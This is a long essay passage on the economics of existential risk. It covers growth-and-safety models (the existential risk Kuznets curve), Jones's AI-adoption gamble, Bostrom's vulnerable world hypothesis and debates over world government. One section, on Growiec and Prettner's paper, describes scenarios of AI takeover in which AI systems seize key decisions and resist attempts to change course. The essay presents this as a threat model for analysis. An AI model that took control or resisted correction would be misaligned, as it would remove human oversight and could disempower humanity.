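An earlier paper with the same title offers a reason to expect the hazard to fall. In the model of Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, workers and scientists can produce either consumption or safety. Safety covers anything that makes a catastrophe less likely, from treaties against nuclear proliferation to protective equipment in laboratories. If C is total consumption and H is the total output of safety goods, the hazard rate is

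δ = constant × C^ε / H^β.

If ε is larger than β, doubling both consumption and safety raises the hazard, by 7% with Aschenbrenner's illustrative values of ε = 0.4 and β = 0.3. A society that always spent the same share of its output on safety would then become more dangerous as it grew. He thinks ε is probably larger than β, because danger has grown along with output over the past century even though the share of output spent on safety seems to have risen. But he couldn't find good data on that share.

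The people in the model change the share as they grow richer, because extra consumption loses value faster than extra life does. Economists use a number, γ, to describe how quickly consumption loses value. Doubling a person's consumption halves the value of one more dollar to them if γ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2. When γ is above 1, there is a limit to how good consumption can make a year of life.

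Jones (2023) estimates in *The A.I. Dilemma* that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or about six times average annual consumption. If γ is 2, doubling everyone's consumption would raise that ratio from 6 to 13. People twice as rich would therefore give up a much larger share of their consumption to avoid the same risk of death. They needn't care about distant generations to do so. The decision-maker in Aschenbrenner's model is selfish and discounts the future by 2% a year.

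Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second model makes the argument easier to follow. A planner chooses what share of potential output to consume, and the rest goes on safety. At the best balance, the benefit of consuming 1% more equals the harm from the extra hazard. One more unit of consumption is worth C^(−γ), so consuming 1% more is worth 1% of C^(1−γ). If it raises the hazard by k%, the expected harm is k% of δV, where V is the discounted value the planner puts on the future. Setting the two equal gives

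δ = C^(1−γ) / (kV).

When γ is above 1, V levels off as people grow rich, so the hazard falls as consumption rises. With a γ of 1.5, quadrupling consumption eventually halves the hazard. When γ is 1, the hazard falls only in inverse proportion to time, which is too slow to keep cumulative risk finite. When γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level. In this model, a society can survive indefinitely only if γ is above 1. Safety spending must also be effective enough that a society could lower the hazard by holding consumption constant and spending all the gains from new technology on safety.

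### The existential risk Kuznets curve

A poor society in this model spends nothing on safety, because it values consumption too highly and its future too little to justify the expense. Each new technology raises the hazard. Once the society is rich enough to start spending on safety, the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this inverted U an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the environmental Kuznets curve, in which pollution rises and then falls as a country grows richer. The curve would explain why we might be living in a time of perils, with enough technology to destroy ourselves but not enough wealth to pay for much safety.

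Faster growth now also lowers cumulative risk in a second way, by bringing the safety spending forward. Even expecting faster growth can help, since people will spend more to protect a better future. In Aschenbrenner's simulation, humanity has a 19.3% chance of long-run survival from today. If the population grows by 2% a year instead of 1% for thirty years, which speeds up research, the chance rises to 20.8%. The faster growth initially raises the hazard, for hundreds of years, so people living then could reasonably conclude that it had been a mistake.

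In Aschenbrenner's model, faster growth improves the chance of survival only if it leaves society permanently richer. When he simulated forty years of faster population growth followed by forty years of none, which left the long-run population unchanged, the chance of survival fell by 0.17 percentage points. The boom raised the hazard while it lasted and did not make the later safety spending happen any sooner. He kept the inverted U in a working paper the following year, *Existential risk and growth* (2020).

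The probabilities are very uncertain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also set today's hazard at about 0.1% per year and γ at 1.5, but their simulation gives a 65% chance of survival instead of 19.3%. In their simulation, the hazard starts to fall about 25 years from now, and jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

Their model also requires people to sacrifice an enormous amount of consumption for safety. With the values they chose, potential output grows by 2% a year, but in the long run consumption grows by only 0.8%. The share of output that people consume therefore halves about every 58 years, and eventually nearly all output goes to safety. Even then, the hazard takes about 170 years to halve.

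Along such a curve, richer years are more dangerous until risk peaks and safer afterwards, so the correlation between danger and value changes sign. But value rises less than consumption does. In the 2024 simulation, a year of life at today's consumption has about two-thirds of the maximum value that consumption could give it, so growth can raise the value of an average person's year by at most about half. The assumption that explains why people buy safety also limits how much growth can improve their lives. A much larger rise in value per century would have to come from more people, or from something that consumption doesn't measure.

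### When speed itself adds danger

Some risks come from developing a technology rather than from having it. For example, an experiment might be dangerous only the first time anyone tries it. Suppose doubling the speed of development multiplies the hazard by 2^ζ. It also halves development time, so cumulative risk changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1). If ζ is 1, speed doesn't affect cumulative risk. This holds for Bostrom's urn if each ball carries its own risk, since drawing the balls faster only changes when the black one comes out. If ζ is 1.5, perhaps because hurried researchers make more mistakes, doubling the speed raises cumulative risk by 41%.

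A good policy response can make faster growth less harmful, because people spend more on safety when more experiments are under way. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a brief acceleration can then lower cumulative risk even if ζ is somewhat above 1. This works best for measures that protect against many experiments at once, such as testing wastewater for new diseases, and doesn't work for safety equipment that every laboratory needs separately. They say their model overemphasizes the first kind.

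Most societies probably face both kinds of risk. Suppose humanity must pass through a certain range of technologies before it is safe. At today's speed, existing technologies contribute 0.2 to cumulative risk and developing new ones contributes 0.05. The first part is inversely proportional to speed. Assume the second is proportional to speed, so that ζ is 2.

| Speed of development | Risk from existing technology | Risk from development | Chance of survival |
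|---|---|---|---|
| Half of today's | 0.4 | 0.025 | 65% |
| Today's | 0.2 | 0.05 | 78% |
| Twice today's | 0.1 | 0.1 | 82% |
| Four times today's | 0.05 | 0.2 | 78% |
| Eight times today's | 0.025 | 0.4 | 65% |

The safest speed in this example is twice today's. In a revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest cumulative risk is typically positive and could easily be high. Faster growth brings both more consumption and more safety up to that rate, but beyond it people have to choose between them.

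*Strategy* (2026), an essay in the business newsletter 2PM, takes the revised paper to mean that slowing down is usually a mistake because risk "is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." But this is true only below the safest growth rate, and nobody has measured whether humanity is above or below that rate. The essay also quotes more careful passages from the paper, which state that the safest rate may be finite and stays positive as long as existing technology poses any risk.

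### What if people don't buy the safety?

These models assume a planner who chooses the world's safety spending, but no such planner exists. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that protection from existential risk is a global public good, which benefits every country whether or not it pays. He treats the planner's choice as an ideal that institutions may approach over the centuries.

The shortfall could be large. If twenty countries of equal size each caused a twentieth of the hazard and cared only about their own citizens, each would bear the full loss from its own restraint but get only a twentieth of the benefit. In the formula above, the hazard at any level of consumption would be twenty times as high as if the countries acted together, assuming they valued the future just as highly. With a γ of 1.5, consumption would have to be 400 times as high before they brought the hazard down to the same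 level. The hazard would still fall eventually, but only after a higher peak and a much longer wait.

Rivalry between countries could prevent even that. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft, one commenter argues that countries may spend on war and dangerous technology because they fear conquest, however rich they are. Wealth makes people value their lives more, but this may lead a government to build a new weapon if it thinks the weapon will save its citizens' lives.

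As Harris explains, Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for the time of perils hypothesis, but objects that the danger in the model comes from consumption, while the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. If so, people could consume less and be no safer. One reply is that knowledge does no damage until somebody uses it, and a society could know how to build a weapon without ever building one. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's later model, the hazard depends directly on technology, which they think answers the objection. It does only if giving up some output can make technology safe. That seems more likely for reactors, which a government can regulate, than for a virus that somebody could make in a small laboratory.

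Aschenbrenner also describes a case in which the hazard keeps rising even when nearly everyone works on safety, because danger grows too quickly with the size of the economy and research yields too little. In his model this happens when (ε − β)/β exceeds a measure of the returns to research, which other economists put between 0.5 and 2. The ratio is one third in his simulation, but it would exceed 0.5 if ε were 0.75 and β were just under 0.5. He finds the case of ever-rising hazard "surprisingly possible" and sets it aside because nothing anyone did would then affect long-run survival.

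Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could overturn their result, but only if it fails severely enough and for long enough to outweigh the benefits of growth. They add that their argument doesn't count against regulation, since growth lowers risk in their model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

### Do people pay more for safety as they grow richer?

People in rich countries will pay a lot to avoid dying. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person. He also estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

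The Kuznets curve depends more on how quickly willingness to pay for safety rises with income. Doubling consumption should raise the amount people will pay for a year of life about 2.2-fold if γ is 1, and more than fourfold if γ is 2. Comparing what rich and poor people pay for safety would therefore be a direct test. Aschenbrenner cites less direct evidence from studies of asset prices and of how much people choose to work, most of which suggest that γ is above 1. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), models in which richer societies "pivot to safety" seem consistent with the data, so we should take seriously the idea that safety deserves more weight than faster growth.

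None of this shows that people will pay to protect the whole world. A person who buys a safer car gets most of the benefit, but one who pays to prevent a pandemic shares the benefit with eight billion others. Ord estimated that, as of 2020, the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk, a little over one cent per person. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the effort, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and many projects meant mainly to prevent smaller disasters. They add that nobody made any such effort three centuries ago, since hardly anyone thought humanity could destroy itself. So spending has risen with income, but knowledge and danger have risen too, and any of the three could explain the increase.

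### Growth as a gamble

Jones makes similar assumptions about consumption but reaches a more cautious conclusion about growth. In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% risk of extinction. Society can stop using it at any time and keep the gains. It should continue as long as the yearly gain in consumption exceeds the risk multiplied by the value of a year of life, so it should stop when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, up from six times today.

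If γ is 1, the ratio rises so slowly that society should use the AI for 40 years. Consumption would grow 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction would be about one in three. If γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. If γ is 3, it should stop after about two and a half years, at a total risk of 2%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should never start using the AI, for any of these values of γ.

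In the second model, society takes the whole risk at once, when it adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table gives the largest one-time risk of extinction that Jones finds worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and 200-year lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and 200-year lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
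| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Longer lives make such a difference because extra years don't lose value as people gain more of them, as extra consumption does. A lower chance of dying from disease can directly offset a higher chance of dying in a catastrophe. Jones's planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, which many people would dispute.

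The result is even more sensitive to how much the planner cares about future people. If the planner gives them nearly full weight, the largest acceptable risk with infinite consumption and a γ of 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1% without longer lives, but rises from 30% to 91% with them. The acceptable risk rises in the second case partly because Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. In a simpler case with a constant number of births and no discounting, doubling lifespans justifies a risk of at most 50%.

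Jones also remarks that existential risk and large benefits from AI are correlated, since AI seems most likely to be dangerous in the worlds where it could raise living standards the most. His figures imply that this correlation hardly matters if γ is 2, because a surviving future with infinite consumption is worth only about 2% more than one with 10% growth. If γ is 1.01, the future with infinite consumption is worth about ten times as much as the other, and the expected value of adopting AI depends heavily on whether the most productive worlds survive.

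Jones is more cautious than Aschenbrenner mainly because society in his models faces no existential risk if it rejects the AI. If the world without AI instead had a 0.1% risk of extinction per year, and the AI would eliminate this risk unless it destroyed humanity at the start, the largest acceptable one-time risk would rise from 4.9% to about 9.6%, with a γ of 2 and 10% growth. Other changes make the gamble less attractive. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a forum post that extends Jones's first model, lets society pause to work on safety and lets the economy grow without AI. This growth weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

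### An economy that grows without people

All of these models assume that people decide what to do with the output and benefit from it. *The Economics of p(doom)*, by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, considers futures in which neither is true. In the paper's scenarios, AI does every economically valuable task better than people. If people keep making the important decisions, growth speeds up somewhat but is limited by how slowly people work. Growth becomes explosive only after a takeover, in which AI systems make the key decisions and people can no longer interfere.

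The outcome depends on the goals of those systems. If their goals favor human flourishing and they can correct those goals as circumstances change, people become enormously wealthy. If their goals conflict with ours, the economy may keep growing while human consumption falls to zero. Growiec and Prettner cite a scenario in which companies with no human involvement trade only with one another. Systems that began with good goals might also later ignore slowly accumulating harm, such as pollution from their own rapid growth, and resist attempts to change course.

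Let p₁ be the probability that such AI arrives, p₂ the probability of a takeover if it does, p₃ the probability that its goals then conflict with ours, and p₄ the probability that goals which are good at first cannot be corrected later. The probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment is

p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If all four probabilities are one half, there is about a 19% chance of explosive growth that ends in disaster and a 6% chance of explosive growth that benefits people. Three-quarters of the worlds with explosive growth therefore end in disaster, while AI destroys none of the worlds without it. In this model, the fastest growth and the danger are strongly correlated because both come from the takeover.

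Another of their illustrations sets the probabilities at 1, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The chance of disaster is similar, at 15%, but the chance of explosive growth that benefits people is 65%. Among the worlds that avoid disaster, 76% have such growth, compared with 8% in the first case. Two people could therefore nearly agree about the probability of survival, S, but disagree greatly about the average value of the surviving futures, F.

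Growiec and Prettner conclude that, for realistic values of γ, a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce the risk and might refuse to develop such AI if some risk remained. The Kuznets curve gives little reason for optimism here, because people could no longer spend the new wealth on safety after a takeover.

### Is stagnation safe?

Stopping growth would avoid the dangers of new technology, but the dangers of existing technology would remain. In *The Risks of Stagnation*, a post introducing his essay *Securing posterity*, Aschenbrenner says that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety." If the hazard stays at any fixed level above zero, catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning the world to its state in 1924. The hazard might be lower than today's, but humanity would have to live through the past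 century's nuclear standoffs again, and if the century were repeated enough times, a standoff would presumably end in disaster.

Growth that slows without stopping could have the same result. With the values in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, long-run survival requires technology to grow faster than the fifth power of time. But Adamczewski argued that physics allows cubic growth at best. If he is right, and if the limit applies to technology as their model defines it, the hazard would fall too slowly and catastrophe would eventually be certain, though it might be very far off. After 2,000 years of steady 2% growth, the hazard in the simulation would be below one in a million per year. But potential output would have grown more than 10¹⁷-fold, which may be impossible.

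Perhaps no civilization lasts forever, so it makes more sense to compare how long each path would last on average. At today's assumed hazard of 0.1% per year, a stagnant world would last about 1,000 more years. A growing world with Aschenbrenner's 19.3% chance of reaching lasting safety would survive for an average of at least 193,000 of the next million years. To match that, a stagnant world would need a hazard of about one in 200,000 per year. To match the 65% chance in the later simulation, it would need a hazard of about one in a million. That is close to the upper limit of one in 870,000 per year that a study cited by Trammell and Aschenbrenner puts on the risk of extinction from natural causes.

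So stagnation could be the better choice for a society that stopped early enough. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum discussion, one commenter imagines a society whose risk is still low but which would face near-certain catastrophe if it climbed the "risk mountain" to reach safety on the other side. That society would do better to stay where it was. The commenter also suggests that people worried about existential risk mostly want to lower the mountain by spending more of the proceeds of growth on safety, rather than to slow growth.

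Whether richer worlds are also safer therefore depends on where most of the danger comes from. If it comes from weapons and other technology that already exist, and people buy more safety as they grow richer, faster-growing worlds will tend to be both richer and more likely to survive. If it comes from haste, military rivalry or machines that escape human control, the fastest-growing worlds may be the most likely to destroy themselves. The guarded civilization at the beginning was stagnant and safe, with a hazard of 0.1% per century. A world that stopped growing at today's assumed hazard would face a risk of nearly 10% per century. To become as safe as the guarded civilization, it would have to give up dangerous technology it already has and make sure nobody built it again.

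## Does safety through central control lower the value of the future?

No government today could guarantee that nobody would ever rebuild a weapon the world had given up. A government with that power would have to watch people closely in every country and overrule any state that refused to cooperate. It might make humanity much safer, but it might also stifle the freedom and variety that help make a future good, or fall under the control of a tyrant whom nobody could remove.

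### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The urn of inventions, with its possible black ball, comes from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). His main example is an imaginary history in which anyone with a battery, some glass and a piece of metal could make a nuclear bomb. Scientists could not have kept the method secret for long, and no government could have collected all the glass and metal. Very few people want to destroy a city, but even one in a million would be about eight thousand people.

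Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless humanity leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is his term for the present state of the world, in which governments can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, no authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict, and people's motives vary widely. Many people act mainly for money, power or status, and a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them too.

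The table gives his four kinds of danger and what might prevent each.

| Danger | Example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Small groups can cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from common materials | Close surveillance in every country |
| Powerful states gain by attacking first | Nuclear arsenals that a surprise attack could wipe out | An authority that can disarm states |
| Many people each do a little harm | A climate several times as sensitive to carbon dioxide as ours | An authority that can make every state enforce limits |
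| An experiment that seems safe is fatal | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Better knowledge, since even a united world would go ahead |

Bostrom considers two alternatives to stronger government and finds both limited. Stopping all technological development would sacrifice so much that he counts it as an existential catastrophe in its own right. Reducing the number of people who want to cause mass destruction would lower the risk only modestly. Nobody knows whether a future weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, so it could take thousands of attackers to devastate civilization or only one. If the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale spanning five powers of ten, halving the number of would-be attackers prevents disaster in only about 6% of cases, which fits Bostrom's own guess of 5% to 10%.

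He therefore concludes that a general ability to survive black balls would require much stronger policing and global governance. In his most extreme illustration, everybody wears a device around the neck that records sound and video. Computers screen the recordings and pass anything suspicious to an officer. At $140 per person each year, monitoring everybody would cost less than 1% of world output. Every country would have to take part, because if one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single state that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone else.

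Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is about disasters less severe than existential catastrophe. He counts civilization as devastated if 15% of the world's people die, or if world output falls by more than half for over a decade. Humanity could recover from many such disasters, so the hypothesis could be true even if existential risk is low. He also defines a version about existential catastrophe but doesn't rely on it. He regards the main hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson is sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance.

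Bostrom also gives no verdict on whether the world should build such powers. Surveillance could help despots prevent rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it to impose its views on everyone. If followers of a harmful ideology took over a world government, political progress might end for good. A dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond, so the surveillance system would have to exist beforehand. A dictator could then take over a working system, a danger Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests requiring several independent parties to agree before anyone can use it. He adds that building the system carefully in calm times might even make tyranny less likely, if it replaced a more reckless project that a government would otherwise start in a crisis.

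### Why totalitarian regimes have not lasted

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that uniting the world could be more dangerous than the threats it is meant to prevent. His chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) is about totalitarian regimes, which try to control nearly every part of life to remake human nature. By the estimates he cites, the Soviet Union, Nazi Germany and Maoist China killed about 110 million civilians. None of them stayed totalitarian for long, and he asks whether that was inevitable or a lucky accident.

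Nazi Germany lasted less than thirteen years, but only because it lost a war. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and Caplan thinks he would probably have ruled for life if he had been less aggressive abroad. Stalin and Mao did rule until they died. Their regimes softened afterwards because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Communist rule was very secure while millions of people were starving, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good, so Caplan rejects the idea that these systems ended because they didn't work.

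On this account, succession was the weak point, and the existence of freer countries made it weaker. Senior officials could see that people there were richer and happier, and many lost faith in their own system. A regime could cut its officials off from foreigners, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, but it would then lose access to new ideas and fall behind, until a stronger country could overthrow it at little risk. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma. Its officials would have no better society to compare with their own, and it could stagnate for centuries without a rival overtaking it.

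Caplan is less worried about surveillance. After Stalin, the Soviet government kept the country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, and cameras would not have revealed the private doubts of party leaders. He expects more danger from technologies that would solve the problem of succession, such as brain scans that detect doubters, genetic screening for obedience, or medicine that keeps a dictator alive. Caplan's argument is therefore a stronger objection to the global governance Bostrom discusses than to the surveillance.

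Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand years. His estimate is 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and 25% if it falls to one. He admits that these figures involve a lot of guesswork. A writer on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, draws on his argument and guesses that even under a world government, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two would be far below 50%, but still thinks the consequences are too terrible to ignore.

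Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a *democratic* world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than today's separate states do. Caplan replied that any world government would probably begin as a democracy, and that the danger is what it might become once nobody outside it is free. Readers had the same argument in 2005 under one of Caplan's posts on Econlib, an economics site. One argued that a planned constitution could balance the powers of a world government, and that a would-be dictator would have no foreign enemy to use as an excuse. Another answered that governments already ignore written limits on their power, and would do so more readily if their subjects had nowhere else to go. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* also emphasizes that people could not leave, and adds that a world government would worsen the problem of voter ignorance.

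Caplan's position also depends on how likely he thinks other catastrophes are. He accepts that a small probability of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were doomed without decisive action. But in a later post on Econlib (2008), he wrote that of all the dangers in the book, only nuclear war gave him pause. Someone who considers engineered pandemics a serious threat could accept everything he says about totalitarianism and still think a world government worth the risk.

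### A permanent loss for a century of safety

A world government could also lower the value of the future without becoming totalitarian. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* describes one that would remove a 1% risk of extinction this century but make all later civilization 5% less valuable by reducing cultural and moral diversity and increasing authoritarian control. If K is the expected value of a surviving future without the government, the gain is 0.01K and the loss is 0.05K, so the government would break even only if the permanent loss were 1%.

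The government does badly here because the loss lasts forever but the example counts only one century of extra safety. The simple model can also show what happens if the protection lasts longer, though MacAskill and Assadi don't make this extension. Suppose that without the government the risk is 1% in every century, so the future is worth 99v. The government cuts the risk to 0.1% until its protection ends, when the risk returns to 1%. Every century is worth 5% less, even after the protection ends.

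| How long the protection lasts | Value of the future with the government | Permanent loss at which it breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 95v | 0.9% |
| 6 centuries | 99v | 5% |
| 10 centuries | 103v | 8% |
| 100 centuries | 175v | 46% |
| Forever | 949v | 90% |

If the protection lasts forever, the government makes the future more than nine times as valuable, even though each century is slightly worse. It would still be worthwhile if it destroyed almost nine-tenths of each century's value. As with the guarded civilization, a much longer future makes up for a poorer one.

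The result is also very different if the loss ends when the protection does. One century of control would then lose about 0.05v and gain about 0.9v. The break-even loss is about 90% however long the control lasts, because each protected century's gain offsets that century's loss. So a temporary emergency government could be worthwhile where a permanent one was not, if people could be sure of ending it. MacAskill and Assadi recommend clauses that make major international laws expire unless countries renew them.

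But the government is worth much less if the danger would have passed anyway. Suppose the risk without it would be 1% this century and 0.1% in every later one. The future would be worth 990v without the government and 949v with it, so even permanent protection would not justify a 5% loss.

Tyranny could reduce the value of the future by far more than 5%. Suppose that uniting the world creates a single 25% chance of a permanent tyranny with no value, and otherwise gives lasting protection while reducing the value of the future by 5%. The future's expected value is still about 712v, compared with 99v in a divided world. If the tyranny were worse than nothing, uniting would be a mistake only if the tyranny were more than about two and a half times as bad as the successful government was good. But if the 25% chance recurs every thousand years, it adds nearly three percentage points to the risk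 in each century, and the future's expected value is only about 31v.

Caplan's estimate doesn't settle which of these is closer to the truth. It covers only the next thousand years, and he counts regimes that last a thousand years as well as those that last forever. If he is right that the danger is greatest when a new leader takes over, it would recur for as long as leaders were mortal.

A permanent tyranny with almost no value is an existential catastrophe. A world government that removed a 1% risk of extinction but brought a 25% risk of such a tyranny would therefore raise existential risk, and even someone who followed Maxipok would reject it. In Forethought's example, a follower of Maxipok would support a world government only because a future that loses 5% of its value still counts as having survived.

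### Variety helps with some mistakes and makes others worse

The 5% in Forethought's example is made up, but there are several reasons to expect some loss. Bostrom suggests that people who knew they were always being recorded might become guarded and conventional. A government without rivals might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way to live. Caplan argues that governments now have to treat people fairly well to stop them from leaving with their money.

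Suppose ten countries all accept some harmful practice, such as cruelty to animals. Each has an independent 50% chance of recognizing the mistake, and the others will copy any country that does. The chance that at least one recognizes it is 99.9%, compared with 50% for a world government that considers the question once. But independence is a disadvantage when a single failure is enough to cause a disaster. If each of the ten countries has a 1% chance of releasing a deadly virus, the chance that at least one does is nearly 10%. Bostrom similarly argues that if enough scientists can each decide whether to publish a dangerous secret, one of them almost certainly will.

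These examples suggest giving a central authority only the power to prevent disasters that one country could impose on all the others, and leaving countries free to differ about everything else. Bostrom's argument supports only powers of roughly this kind. A government would need to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, and a global authority would need to settle the disputes between states that could end in devastation. An authority with only these powers might reduce the future's value by much less than 5%.

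Caplan doubts that such limits would hold. He imagines a world environmental agency that starts by enforcing a treaty. Environmental rules affect most of the economy, so an agency with enough power to succeed would end up running much of its members' domestic policy. He also notes that totalitarian movements have always claimed that only great sacrifices could end a grave evil facing the world, and fear of extinction could serve the same purpose.

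### How control could make the future better

Central control could also make the future more valuable if humanity survives. An effective world government would prevent wars, including those that don't threaten civilization, so countries could spend less on weapons. Bostrom estimates that eliminating most nuclear weapons during the Cold War would have saved more than ten trillion dollars. He also thinks that good policing could reduce crime and the need for harsh punishments, and that people who could trust strangers might find new ways to work and live together. If these benefits outweighed the loss of variety, central control would make the future both safer and more valuable.

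A deeper reason for control is that competition may gradually destroy what makes life worth living. *The future of human evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes futures in which evolution continues to produce complex and intelligent forms of organization but eliminates every kind of being we care about. Evolution favours whatever survives and spreads, whether or not it is capable of happiness or friendship. Bostrom argues that, under certain conditions, the only way to prevent this would be a globally coordinated policy to change which traits help future beings succeed.

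Some harmful competition is a race that every participant would like to stop. Two civilizations might waste most of a galaxy's resources rushing to claim it first, though both would prefer to go slowly. They could avoid the waste with an agreement they both trusted, and they would not need a world government if they could enforce it themselves.

Agreement is much harder if some participants have an advantage *because* of what they value. A locust-like group, for example, would want only to consume resources and spread as quickly as possible. It would burn each galaxy to reach the next one slightly faster. A group that wants to fill galaxies with happy lives can't copy this strategy without destroying the resources it needs. It can't offer the locusts a better deal either, because they don't want anything that slower growth would give them. Other groups might have to restrain the locusts by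 force or prevent them from arising.

How much of the future's value such locusts threaten depends on whether settled groups could defend their territory. One critic of the argument thinks it about 80% likely that defenders in space would have the advantage, and so estimates that leaving the locusts alone would lose about 20% of the future's value. On that estimate, a central authority that prevented this loss but itself lost 5% of the future's value would make the surviving future almost a fifth more valuable. But nobody has seen a conflict between galaxies, and an authority strong enough to prevent one might itself be oppressive or stagnant.

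Caplan and Bostrom expect opposite effects from competition, and both could be right about different periods. Competition makes governments treat people well as long as they need them as workers, taxpayers or soldiers. If technology made most people useless to their governments, a state that spent heavily on their welfare might be outcompeted by one that didn't. Competition would then push governments to neglect their people.

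### A single point of failure

A world government might lower the value of the future without making it much safer. In the 1% example, a government that lowers the value of every century by 5% has to keep the total risk below about 0.95% per century to be worthwhile. If its policing leaves a risk of 0.1%, its own mistakes can add no more than about 0.85 percentage points.

When one country makes a terrible mistake, others may survive it or learn from it, but a world government's mistakes would affect everyone. A world government would not prevent the fatal experiment in the last row of Bostrom's table, because everyone would agree to carry it out. Stronger policing within each country could also make the world more dangerous without global governance. Bostrom points out that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were very good at collecting taxes, drafting soldiers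 and spreading propaganda.

Concentrated power can also make danger harder to notice. Caplan recalls that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Millions of lives depended on one leader's beliefs, and subordinates were afraid that reporting bad news would look disloyal. But the same regime developed nuclear weapons very quickly once Stalin made them its top priority. Caplan concludes that totalitarian regimes are less likely to foresee disasters but in some ways better equipped to handle those they take seriously. A totalitarian world government might therefore enforce a ban on a known weapon effectively but struggle to recognize the danger of a new one.

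### Evidence from autocracies and democracies

The clearest evidence is on famine. Mao's Great Leap Forward caused a famine that killed about 30 million people, by the estimate Caplan cites. The economist Amartya Sen observed that famines don't happen in functioning democracies, where newspapers report hunger and governments have to win elections. Established democracies have also rarely if ever gone to war with each other, though they have often fought other kinds of state.

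The evidence on growth is more mixed. Caplan says many countries that "did nothing" about poverty in the twentieth century gradually became rich, while those that waged total war on it often stagnated and went hungry. But he distinguishes totalitarian regimes from ordinary authoritarian ones, which have lasted much longer and often provide reasonable prosperity.

These comparisons are weak evidence about a world state. There have been few totalitarian regimes, and the collapse of the Soviet bloc was so interconnected that Caplan counts it as roughly one observation. Dictatorships also tend to arise in countries that already have other problems, so dictatorship doesn't explain all of their failures. Above all, every government in history has had neighbours. A starving country can import food, and its people may be able to flee, but a failing world state could get no help from outside. Peace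 between democracies concerns relations between separate states, whereas the danger in a world with only one state would be civil war.

The evidence is also more about dictatorship than about unified government. If a free press and elections prevent famine, a democratic world government that kept both might prevent it too. We can't infer from these comparisons how likely such a government would be to stay democratic for a thousand years.

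### Safety without a world government

Countries have reduced some global dangers without giving up their independence. Under the Montreal Protocol, they phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Partly because of treaties, only nine states have nuclear weapons. Technology has also helped. By the mid-1960s, both superpowers could hide enough missiles in submarines to retaliate after a surprise attack, which made attacking first much less tempting.

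But treaties work less well when countries believe their survival is at stake. Decades of negotiation have achieved only limited nuclear disarmament, even though every government understood the danger. Bostrom doubts that the world would do better against a more dangerous weapon, because such a weapon might also give states stronger reasons to break an agreement.

Another approach is to change the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom recommends speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, so that the defence exists before the weapon. For example, he would discourage research on using lasers to enrich uranium, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly compensate for making bombs easier to build. Caplan thinks that in a decentralized world it is extremely difficult to prevent the development of anything people want to buy. If he is right, speeding up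 defences will be easier than holding back weapons.

Many defences against biological threats are possible. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would no longer need their own machines. Governments could check the backgrounds of people who work with dangerous viruses, protect whistleblowers and improve air filters. A commenter on the forum post *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that very good vaccines or protective equipment could make mass surveillance unnecessary even after a dangerous discovery in biotechnology. Another commenter replies that Bostrom would agree, since he analyses global surveillance without claiming it is the answer to every threat.

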